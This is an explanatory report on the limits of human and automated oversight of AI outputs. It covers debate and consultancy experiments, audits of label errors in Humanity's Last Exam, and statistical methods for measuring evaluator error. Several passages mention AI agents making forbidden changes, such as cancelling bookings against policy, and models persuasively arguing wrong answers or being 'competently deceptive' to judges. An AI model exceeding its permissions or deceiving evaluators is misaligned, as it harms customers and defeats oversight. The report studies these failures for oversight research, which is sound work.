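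People who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs replicating. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the planned analysis found no reliable benefit. Only the people without arguments did significantly worse than the model alone, but that does not establish that the arguments helped.

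The arguments made one result, the Brier score, worse. People who read both arguments scored 0.376, and people who did not scored 0.329. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. In its simplest form, giving 90% to the right answer scores 0.01 and giving 90% to the wrong answer scores 0.81. Some researchers add the squared gaps for both answers, which doubles the score, so it is safest to compare scores only within one experiment.

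The likely reason is that people without the arguments trusted the model more, and it was right three-quarters of the time. People can therefore get a good Brier score by deferring to the model. The same confidence in a model that was wrong half the time would not give them a good score.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the first experiment, participants could check the model only against itself, and they spent about seven minutes on each question. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The subjects were similar, but the medical questions were about surgery and the Lojban task was translation. This time the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave one written answer to each question and was again right 75% of the time.

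Participants gave a probability before they saw the AI's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Participants with these questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them, a difference that chance could explain.

Research increased participants' average confidence in the AI's answer, even on questions where the AI was wrong. But from start to finish, the odds they gave to the AI's answer grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. Research also roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer, averaged over all questions. That average would also rise, however, if participants became more confident in every answer from a model that is usually right.

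It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after looking for a problem and finding none. Suppose a researcher starts at 75% confidence, would find a contradiction in 30% of wrong answers, and would never find one in a right answer. If the search finds nothing, the researcher's confidence should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%, even when the answer is wrong.

Across all wrong answers, though, this researcher's average confidence should fall. It drops to zero in the 30% of cases where the search succeeds and rises to 81% in the rest, for an average of 57%. In the experiment, participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have either given too much weight to supporting evidence or expected their searches to expose errors more often than they did.

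Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the participants' notes also fit another explanation. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." That person may have searched fairly but overestimated what a layperson could find out about a surgical condition in 20 minutes. Either way, an evaluator in an audit would pass a faulty output and be more confident than before.

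GPT-4's guidance was not much help in finding its mistakes. Subject experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 items GPT-4 had answered wrongly were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Among the first 67 participants, people with the guidance did slightly worse than people without it. The other 39 participants received $15 for each correct answer, and the guidance made no clear difference to them. Even with that bonus, research raised confidence in wrong answers.

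Ten more people answered the questions with web search alone and never saw the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the AI's answers pulls both good and bad researchers towards the AI's score.

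Independent answers could be more useful for auditing the AI's answers than for replacing them. If people working alone made errors unrelated to the AI's, comparing the two sets of answers would flag about 73% of the AI's mistakes and 27% of its correct answers. The real detection rate would probably be lower, because questions that mislead a model often mislead people too.

### An earlier success and what may explain it

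In contrast to these results, an earlier experiment at Anthropic found that people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and people working without it (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). The experiment used a sandwiching design, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts.

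Participants answered two kinds of multiple-choice question, both with four options. The exam questions came from MMLU, a test covering many school, university and professional subjects. The story questions were about texts of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
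| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The figures come from only four people for each kind of question. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each, but excluded one from each group who did much better unaided than the others and outperformed the model. The exclusions fit the design, which required participants to know less than the model, but they also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which they couldn't do in real oversight.

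Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the model had contributed to the gain. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for the exam questions. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not.

A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess on the rest. With four options, a score of 57% means that k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.57, so k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer whenever they do not know, and the model is right with probability m, they score:

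k + (1 − k)m

With m = 0.57, this comes to about 76%, without anyone having to detect a mistake in the model's reasoning. Bowman and colleagues observed 75%.

The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions whose answers people know and those they do not. The model probably does worse on the hard ones, so some critical judgement may have contributed to the result.

The transcripts offer some support for the simpler explanation. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A second dataset, with a stronger model, had the same pattern. This is only weak evidence that conversation did not help, because people probably send more messages about questions they find difficult.

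On the story questions, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy. They note that participants could hardly have known the answer in advance, because nobody had time to read the story. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the text. They could therefore check its claims against a source they understood, which is much harder for a layperson researching surgery.

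Under the simple strategy, the team's advantage over the model is k(1 − m), which shrinks as the model improves. With k = 0.43, the advantage is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90% and less than half a point at 99%. The real decline may be steeper, because a better model is also likely to know more of what the person knows.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people knew little about. A score of 55% on two-option questions suggests that participants knew about 10% of the answers (k ≈ 0.10). If they had used that knowledge perfectly and otherwise accepted the model's answer, they would have scored about 78%. They scored 71%, so they either could not tell which answers they knew or overruled the model too often.

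### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, at least when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half of the time.

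*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound truthful without being truthful. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters and consultants could read. When skilled human debaters took those roles, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 took the roles instead.

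Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges rejected 87% of its arguments for a wrong answer, but only 60% of those made by human consultants. In about half of the mistakes after human consultancies, the judge had failed to elicit the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to reveal.

The judges had no opinions about the stories beforehand, so confirmation bias could have little effect. Two later experiments used judges who did have prior beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about developments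 in science and technology on which roughly half of them held a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| | Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

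In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Judges also had better Brier scores after debate, 0.231 compared with 0.335. Debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though chance could explain the 5-point difference.

Rahman and colleagues also separated the consultancies by whether the adviser was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first opinion. Judges who started out right kept the right answer 49% of the time when a wrong adviser contradicted them. Judges who started out wrong reached the right answer only 19% of the time when a wrong adviser agreed with them. People who start out right may simply know more about the claim, so confirmation bias may not explain the whole difference. Even so, judges' detection rate was much lower for errors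 that matched what they already believed. The pathologists' estimates suggested that specialists who see AI suggestions have a similar weakness.

Carro and colleagues' evidence is less decisive than their paper's title implies. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% among 92 people, but 58% in a group of that size is not clearly better than guessing. The 80 people in the consultancy group started at 51%, and the final difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

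The individual changes of mind are more persuasive. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. If people had switched at random, about 14 of those 23 changes would have been to the right answer. After a consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of three judges who had read the same debate. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65% of the time, the best result in the experiment. In a separate group, discussion between judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after. This fits the arithmetic of majority votes, which correct fewer errors when judges make the same ones, as they may after discussion.

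Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In the same paper, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way to get training labels from a weaker AI judge. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in this setting only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

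### Debate against simple deference

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, provided that consultants had to defend the wrong answer in half of the sessions. A judge who accepts everything such a consultant claims is right 50% of the time, which is easy to beat. A deployed model, by contrast, argues for the answer it chooses, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues used this setup, called open consultancy, in their second experiment.

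The COVID-19 data give a rough idea of how much the condition matters. Across the sessions in which the adviser agreed with the judge and those in which it disagreed, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If these rates stayed the same for an adviser that was right 70% of the time, consultancy would give 70% accuracy, the same as debate or accepting every answer. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, accepting every answer would beat debate by 20 percentage points. Judges would probably defer more to such an adviser, which would bring their accuracy closer to its own.

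Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They also cite research by Kenton and colleagues, in which AI judges did no better overall when they heard both sides, but did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiment with two arguments.

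For an audit, the better result on wrong answers may matter more than the lack of overall gain. A judge in a debate cannot defer to the model without knowing which side is arguing for the model's own answer. If judges were 70% accurate on every kind of claim, they would reject 70% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 37% under consultancy, but they would also reject 30% of its right answers, compared with 16%. However, judges are unlikely to be equally accurate on every kind of claim. When a model is wrong because it lacks a fact, the copy that argues for the correct answer may lack that fact too.

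### Experts and newer models

Participants in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues were not experts in what they judged, and both models date from 2023. In the second experiment, 16 participants did report professional experience or advanced study in medicine, and ten in law. This experience did not clearly predict better answers, but the analysis pooled all the subject areas, so it is a weak test of whether doctors judge medical answers better. The judges in the debate experiments were not experts in the disputed questions either.

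Recchia and colleagues caution that the confirmation bias they observed may not extend to expert judges, for whom evaluation is easier. An expert starts with a larger k and is more likely to recognise a source that contradicts the model. Confidence should therefore rise less after a failed search when the question is within the expert's competence. The rise could well persist for questions outside that competence, where an expert depends on the model's account much as a layperson does.

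The condition for beating deference also applies to experts, because it depends only on s, f and the model's failure rate. It becomes harder to meet as models improve. An expert panel could far outperform the participants and still make a very accurate model's answers worse by overruling it. The panel could nevertheless help estimate how often the model fails, or send doubtful cases to someone who can investigate them properly.

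The participants' success at catching contradictions is the result least likely to hold for later models. Many of the 40 good detections in the first experiment depended on GPT-3.5 giving different answers to related questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that this method would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive. They also cite work by Khan and colleagues in which stronger consultants won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate. An evaluator's detection rate can therefore fall when only the model changes, so a rate measured on one model may be too high for its successor.

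## Audits of expert-labelled data and ways to measure evaluator error

In the experiments so far, researchers could count an evaluator's mistakes because they already knew the right answers. Developers and hospitals often have only expert labels, and errors in them stay hidden until someone checks the labels. Several groups have checked the labels in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions that AI developers use to compare their models.

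### How wrong answers entered Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built Humanity's Last Exam from questions that nearly 1,000 experts submitted. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Experts supplied an answer and a worked solution with each question, and several leading models then tried to answer it. Exact-answer questions went forward only if every model got them wrong. About 70,000 attempts yielded 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to refine and select them, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are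 wrong*.

The filter kept hard questions, but also questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and that no model gave the same wrong answer. All 2,100 would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. The filtered dataset can therefore contain many errors even if the experts rarely make them. A hospital that saved only the cases in which its doctors overruled an AI system would increase the share of cases with doctors' errors in the same way.

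### What the rechecks found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, published the best-known recheck of Humanity's Last Exam. It examined the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

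The makers had run their own audits before release. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student disputed an answer, the students, organisers and question authors discussed it until they agreed. The makers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and audited a new sample of 200. They finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

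Phan and colleagues also report that a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method and result. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's therefore comes from the rule for combining experts' verdicts, as it did for the prescription renewals in Utah.

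The makers have good reasons to want more than one reviewer. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer. Some answers came from the authors' own experiments, so a literature search could not confirm them. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that settled the question.

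But a discussion that includes the author can also hide errors. The author often knows the most about the topic and has a stake in the answer, since accepted questions earned co-authorship and the best ones earned up to $5,000. A reviewer who ends up agreeing with the author may have learned something or may have deferred, and the final agreement doesn't show which. The true error rate could be above or below 18%.

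Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions for Alibaba. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, and several AI models attempted each question repeatedly. In-house experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 undecided.

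| Recheck | Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' audits | Students, then authors and organisers | Two samples of 200 | 15.4% disputed |
| Makers' targeted review | Several experts | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| FutureHouse | AI agent and independent experts | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% contradicted |
| Zhai and colleagues | Outside experts, AI models and in-house experts | All 2,500 | 668 accepted, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided |

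Many of the 1,143 revised questions had flaws only in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The scores allow a rough estimate of how many flaws did matter. With the revised test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 points on all text-only questions and by 38.04 points, from 14% to 52%, on those whose wording or answer had changed. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the rise, the changed ones made up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the text-only test. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also give 26%. Some of those changes corrected only notation, so fewer than 26% of the answers may have been wrong, but some of the undecided questions probably have wrong answers too.

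All seven models with published scores, including those from Alibaba's competitors, gained between 30 and 40 points on the changed questions. This makes favouritism towards Alibaba's own models unlikely, but it is only partial evidence that the new answers are right. Models had helped to identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the experts may have moved some answers towards the answers models tend to give, and models from different companies can share mistakes.

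One of the revised questions shows how hard it can be to tell whether an answer is wrong. It concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips can calculate slightly different probabilities in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate might still give the original answer.

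### Errors by field

Experts reviewed the 1,832 questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept immediately, and the results differed by field. They rejected 37% of the official answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine, and could nearly always reach a verdict in these fields. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers and were unsure about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. These figures cover only questions already under suspicion, so they are not error rates for whole fields.

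Whether an answer was left undecided also depended as much on the reviewers as on the authors. The repair stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, while questions from fields where answers are harder to verify usually went into the undecided group. An audit that counted only proven errors could therefore report its lowest error rates in the fields its reviewers understood least.

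### The smaller, refined test

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, and the company uses it in its overall ranking of models. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update with new questions and corrections.

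Removing disputed questions can reduce errors, but it cannot remove wrong answers that every reviewer accepts. Suppose that 20 of every 100 official answers are wrong, and that reviewers dispute 15 of these but accept the other five along with all 80 correct answers. Dropping the disputed questions cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%, because five of the remaining 85 answers are still wrong. A further check by the same reviewers would find none of those five errors.

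### A judge that is consistent and wrong

An audit of tau2-bench, a test of AI agents, shows the same problem in an automated evaluator. The agents handle simulated customer requests and can change records in a database, and the benchmark scores them by comparing the final database with an answer key. Companies that run such agents usually have no key, so they may ask another language model to read the conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded.

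*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 airline and retail conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but agreed with the benchmark's score only 56.2% of the time. Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy.

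The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When the stronger judge also had the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

A simple rule that uses no language model caught all 11 by flagging any conversation in which the database changed when the task called for no change. But the rule needs part of the answer key, which a company with real customers would not have. The key also misses some policy violations. Im cites an earlier study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' database changes broke policy even though the final database matched the key.

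The failures were also concentrated in airline conversations. Without added safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of these and 0.8% of retail conversations. A judge that never notices such changes would therefore look much more accurate in retail, because there are fewer to miss.

### Why similar experts repeat a mistake

A recheck, like a majority vote, cannot expose a mistake that all the experts share, such as one caused by an outdated rule they learned in training. If rechecking experts repeat the original mistake in a third of cases, the recheck can find at most two-thirds of the errors.

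Using different kinds of evaluator helps to the extent that their errors differ. FutureHouse's agent searched more papers than a reviewer could in a few minutes, but it could not detect a mistake repeated throughout the literature. The models in *HLE-Verified* did not necessarily share an individual author's misconception, but they had learned from much of the same published material.

### Agreement between three evaluators

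Evaluators who share a blind spot can still agree on most of their labels. Suppose three doctors each review the same 3,000 AI-written diagnoses, of which 600 are faulty. They all miss the same 120 faults (4% of the diagnoses) because these involve a disease that none of them would recognise. On another 150 diagnoses (5%), only one doctor is wrong. Each doctor makes 50 of these mistakes, of which 20 are missed faults and 30 are false alarms. All three doctors therefore agree on 95% of the diagnoses, including the 120 faulty ones they all miss.

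| | All three flag it | Two flag it | One flags it | Nobody flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 420 | 60 | 0 | 120 | 600 |
| Sound | 0 | 0 | 90 | 2,310 | 2,400 |
| What the hospital sees | 420 | 60 | 90 | 2,430 | 3,000 |

The hospital sees only the bottom row. It does not know that 120 of the 2,430 diagnoses that nobody flagged are faulty.

A common way to summarise such data is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It adjusts for the fact that two people who guess will sometimes agree:

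κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between two evaluators, and pₑ is the rate expected if each flagged the same number of items at random. Any two of the doctors disagree on 100 diagnoses, so pₒ is 96.7%. Each flags 490 diagnoses, or 16.3%, so pₑ is 0.163² + 0.837², or 72.7%. Kappa is therefore 0.88, which counts as almost perfect agreement under a widely used rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 0.8.

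The independence assumption in kappa is used only to calculate pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa does not estimate how often the doctors are right. Anyone who reads 0.88 as evidence of accuracy is also assuming that the doctors rarely make the same mistake.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. If only 300 of the diagnoses were faulty and the doctors made the same number of each kind of mistake, kappa would fall to 0.72 even though they disagreed no more often. So kappa measured on a test set with many faults is a poor guide to kappa in routine use.

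### Estimating the truth from the verdicts

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each evaluator's error rates without an answer key. Their method is called a latent-truth model because it treats the ground truth as unknown. It can start by treating the majority verdict as correct and calculating each evaluator's detection rate and false alarm rate. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty, giving more weight to reliable evaluators. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

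In the standard model, evaluators err independently once the ground truth is fixed. For example, if three doctors review a faulty diagnosis, one doctor missing the fault does not make the others more likely to miss it. If each doctor detects a given fault with probability s, all three miss it with probability (1 − s)³.

The doctors in the example break this assumption badly. Each catches 460 of the 600 faults, so s is 0.77. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only about eight faults, but they all miss 120. The model instead treats nearly all the unflagged diagnoses as sound:

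| | Dawid–Skene estimate | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 16% | 20% |
| Each doctor's detection rate | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Each doctor's false alarm rate | About 1.2% | About 1.2% |

The model fits the data exactly, so a test of fit cannot reveal a problem with the model. Three doctors can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the shares of these patterns add up to one, the data supply seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the failure rate, three detection rates and three false alarm rates.

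Data from more evaluators can reveal some kinds of dependence between their errors, but not whether an item that nobody flags is sound or has a flaw that they all missed. More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but they need either some items with known answers or an assumption about how common such errors are.

### Limits on accuracy without an answer key

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) uses agreement to set an upper limit on people's average accuracy and a lower limit on a model's accuracy, without estimating the truth. If the model's lower limit is above the people's upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average person.

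To derive the upper limit, let aᵢ be the probability that person i is right. Two people who are both right must agree, so the probability that they agree is at least the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that people's correct answers are positively correlated, so that one person being right never makes another less likely to be right. This gives:

P(i and j agree) ≥ P(i and j are both right) ≥ aᵢaⱼ

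Averaging over all pairs, including each person paired with themselves, turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy. So:

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

This does not require independence, so it holds even when experts share errors. In the example, the limit is 98.9%, or about 98.3% with a tighter approximation that leaves out each doctor's agreement with themselves. The doctors' true accuracy is 94.3%, which is below both figures. The limit does not show that the doctors are accurate, because it would also hold if they were right far less often.

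The lower limit on a model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the people's combined label. This limit holds if, when that label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the wrong one. With only two possible answers, the model must be right on at least half of the items where the combined label is wrong. Xu and colleagues call this a mild assumption because even random guessing satisfies it.

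A model that learns from people's labels can do worse than random guessing on their shared errors. Suppose the hospital trains an AI checker that always reproduces the doctors' majority verdict. It agrees with the majority 100% of the time, so the calculated lower limit on its accuracy is also 100%. But it is wrong on the 120 faults in the blind spot, so its true accuracy is 96%, which is still higher than the average doctor's.

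Xu and colleagues tested their two assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, for which a computer had counted the right answers. Ten online workers labelled 100 pictures for each of two tasks, and both assumptions held. In the harder task, naming the most common shape, the weaker of two models was right on 58% of the pictures that the workers' combined label got wrong. But the models had trained on 128 or 512 computer-generated pictures, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes.

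They then applied the limits to language tasks with no independent answer key. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best model agreed with the human labels 97.1% of the time, above the upper limit of 96.0% for the average person. When the same reviews had five possible labels, no model they examined passed the limit. The evidence for superhuman accuracy is weaker here than in the picture tests, because models for such tasks normally train on human labels and could have learned the annotators' shared errors.

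### Planting known errors

Planted errors provide ground truth for part of the work. The hospital adds diagnoses it knows are faulty to a doctor's normal workload and counts how many the doctor flags. This method does not require the doctors' verdicts to be independent of each other, because the hospital can test each doctor separately. Its key assumption is that a doctor is as likely to catch a planted error as a real one.

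In the example, one fault in five lies in the blind spot, and each doctor catches 460 of the 480 others, or 96%. Suppose the hospital plants 200 errors:

- If 40 of them involve the unfamiliar disease, as they would if the planted errors matched the real ones, a doctor should catch about 153 of the 200. The estimated detection rate is 0.77, which is correct.
- If all 200 are wrong doses or mixed-up blood results, a doctor should catch about 192. The estimate is 0.96, the same misleading figure that the Dawid–Skene model gave.

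With 200 planted errors, the second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.92 to 0.98, and planting more would only narrow that interval around the wrong value. In general, if a share b of real faults lies in the blind spot and doctors catch a share s₀ of the rest, the true detection rate is (1 − b)s₀. Planted errors estimate this rate correctly only if the same share of them lies in the blind spot. Staff who do not know about the blind spot are unlikely to plant any errors there.

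*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) provides some evidence that detection rates may not carry over between tasks. AI agents in the study had a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time, usually off by one or two or with two digits swapped. Several models sometimes repeated a calculation to check it when they solved arithmetic problems, but none of the models did so in a chemistry task with the same calculator. The experiment did not test human evaluators, but a hospital faces the same risk if it measures how often evaluators catch simple planted dosage errors and applies that rate to complex diagnoses.

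The experiment also shows why the hospital must decide in advance what counts as a catch. Models often replaced the calculator's wrong number with the right one without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake. Software that looked for repeated calculations recorded no check, even though the models had corrected the error. Similarly, a doctor might correct a wrong dose planted in a draft while editing it, without marking the draft as faulty. The patient would not receive the wrong dose, but an audit that counted only marked drafts would record a miss.

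Real errors discovered by means other than the original review are better for testing evaluators than invented ones. For example, a hospital could use diagnoses that doctors approved but that a later scan or a patient's return proved wrong. These cases include errors that careful reviewers missed, but they leave out errors that nobody ever discovers.

Because of the low-prevalence effect, a workload with many planted errors will make doctors look better at catching errors than they are in normal use. If the hospital plants only a few errors, it may need months to collect enough verdicts for a precise estimate, and the AI system may have changed by then.

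## What biased labels do to a model trained on them

A hospital can train a model on its doctors' labels without ever having measured the doctors' errors. What the model learns depends on whether those errors are random or systematic.

Suppose the hospital wants an AI checker that marks diagnoses as sound or faulty, and doctors label 10,000 past diagnoses to train it. First, assume that every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the case. Training works somewhat like a majority vote over similar cases, so with enough data the checker still learns the correct rule.

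Assume instead that the doctors always mislabel one unfamiliar disease, which makes up 10% of cases, and label every other case correctly. In a training set of 100 cases, about ten involve the disease, and the checker may not yet treat them as a separate group. In a set of 10,000, about 1,000 do, and the checker learns to repeat the doctors' mistake reliably.

Developers usually test a model on labelled cases that they held back from training. If the same doctors labelled those cases, the test ranks the two checkers the wrong way round:

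| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-back expert labels | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement with ground truth | 100% | 90% |

The second result depends on whether the checker can recognise the disease. A less capable checker might sometimes do better, because it would judge those cases by their resemblance to ordinary faulty diagnoses. With more data and a more capable model, the checker imitates the doctors more exactly, which improves its judgments except in the doctors' blind spot.

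### How much label noise networks tolerate

There is good evidence that neural networks learn well from very noisy labels, and one argument for optimism is that biased ratings should therefore do only modest harm. A network can learn to read handwritten digits even when its training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct digit still has a narrow lead, because it gets about 3 of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets about 2.

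The network's accuracy depends on the right answer being more common in the labels than any single wrong one. When the labelling errors are concentrated on one wrong answer, accuracy falls from nearly 90% to about 50% as that answer becomes as common as the right one. If the wrong answer were clearly more common, a network that chose the most likely label would be wrong almost every time.

A checker that chooses the most likely label can tolerate wrong labels only if they are a minority within each kind of case it can recognise. If doctors detect 60% of faults of some kind, the checker can learn to flag all of them, but if they detect 40%, it learns to flag none. It can still learn the correct rule from a dataset with 40% random errors, although it needs roughly 16 times as many labels as it would with 10%. A dataset with only 4% wrong labels can leave the checker with a permanent blind spot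 if all the errors concern the same disease.

Real human labels contain both kinds of error. On a well-known collection of small photographs, three sets of human labels matched the reference labels 82% to 83% of the time, while networks trained on noisy human labels reached 85% to 90%. Some of the annotators' mistakes must have cancelled out. But *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) describes the noise in human image labels as "highly structured", because people omit some labels much more often than others. For example, someone describing a picture of a banana may not mention that it is yellow. If most people leave this out, a model trained on their descriptions learns to predict what people mention rather than everything the picture contains.

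### An error floor under human supervision

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that a model trained only on human signals has a minimum error that no amount of data can remove. Let R\*(f) be the average error of a model f measured against the correct answers, and R_H(f) its average error measured against the human signals. Training can only minimise R_H. The main theorem has three central assumptions:

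- All the information about the correct answers reaches the model through the human signals.
- With enough data, training finds a model with the lowest possible R_H.
- Every model with the lowest R_H has an R\* at least γ above the lowest possible R\*, where γ is greater than zero.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the model's error stays at least γ above the minimum in the long run. The second assumption implies that training ends at one of the models with the lowest R_H, and the third implies that all of these are at least γ worse than the best model.

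The third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. If the hospital's errors are random, the checker that fits the labels best is the correct one, so γ is zero and the theorem does not apply. γ is 10% when the errors are systematic, but only because that is a premise of the example. A hospital cannot use the theorem to find out which kind of error it has.

Rodriguez Dominguez also counts annotation noise as one of three sources of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the loss of detail when people turn a judgement into words or labels. With unlimited data, however, noise with no consistent direction does not contribute to the floor. In the paper's example, which uses numerical labels and squared error, such noise does not change the rule that fits best.

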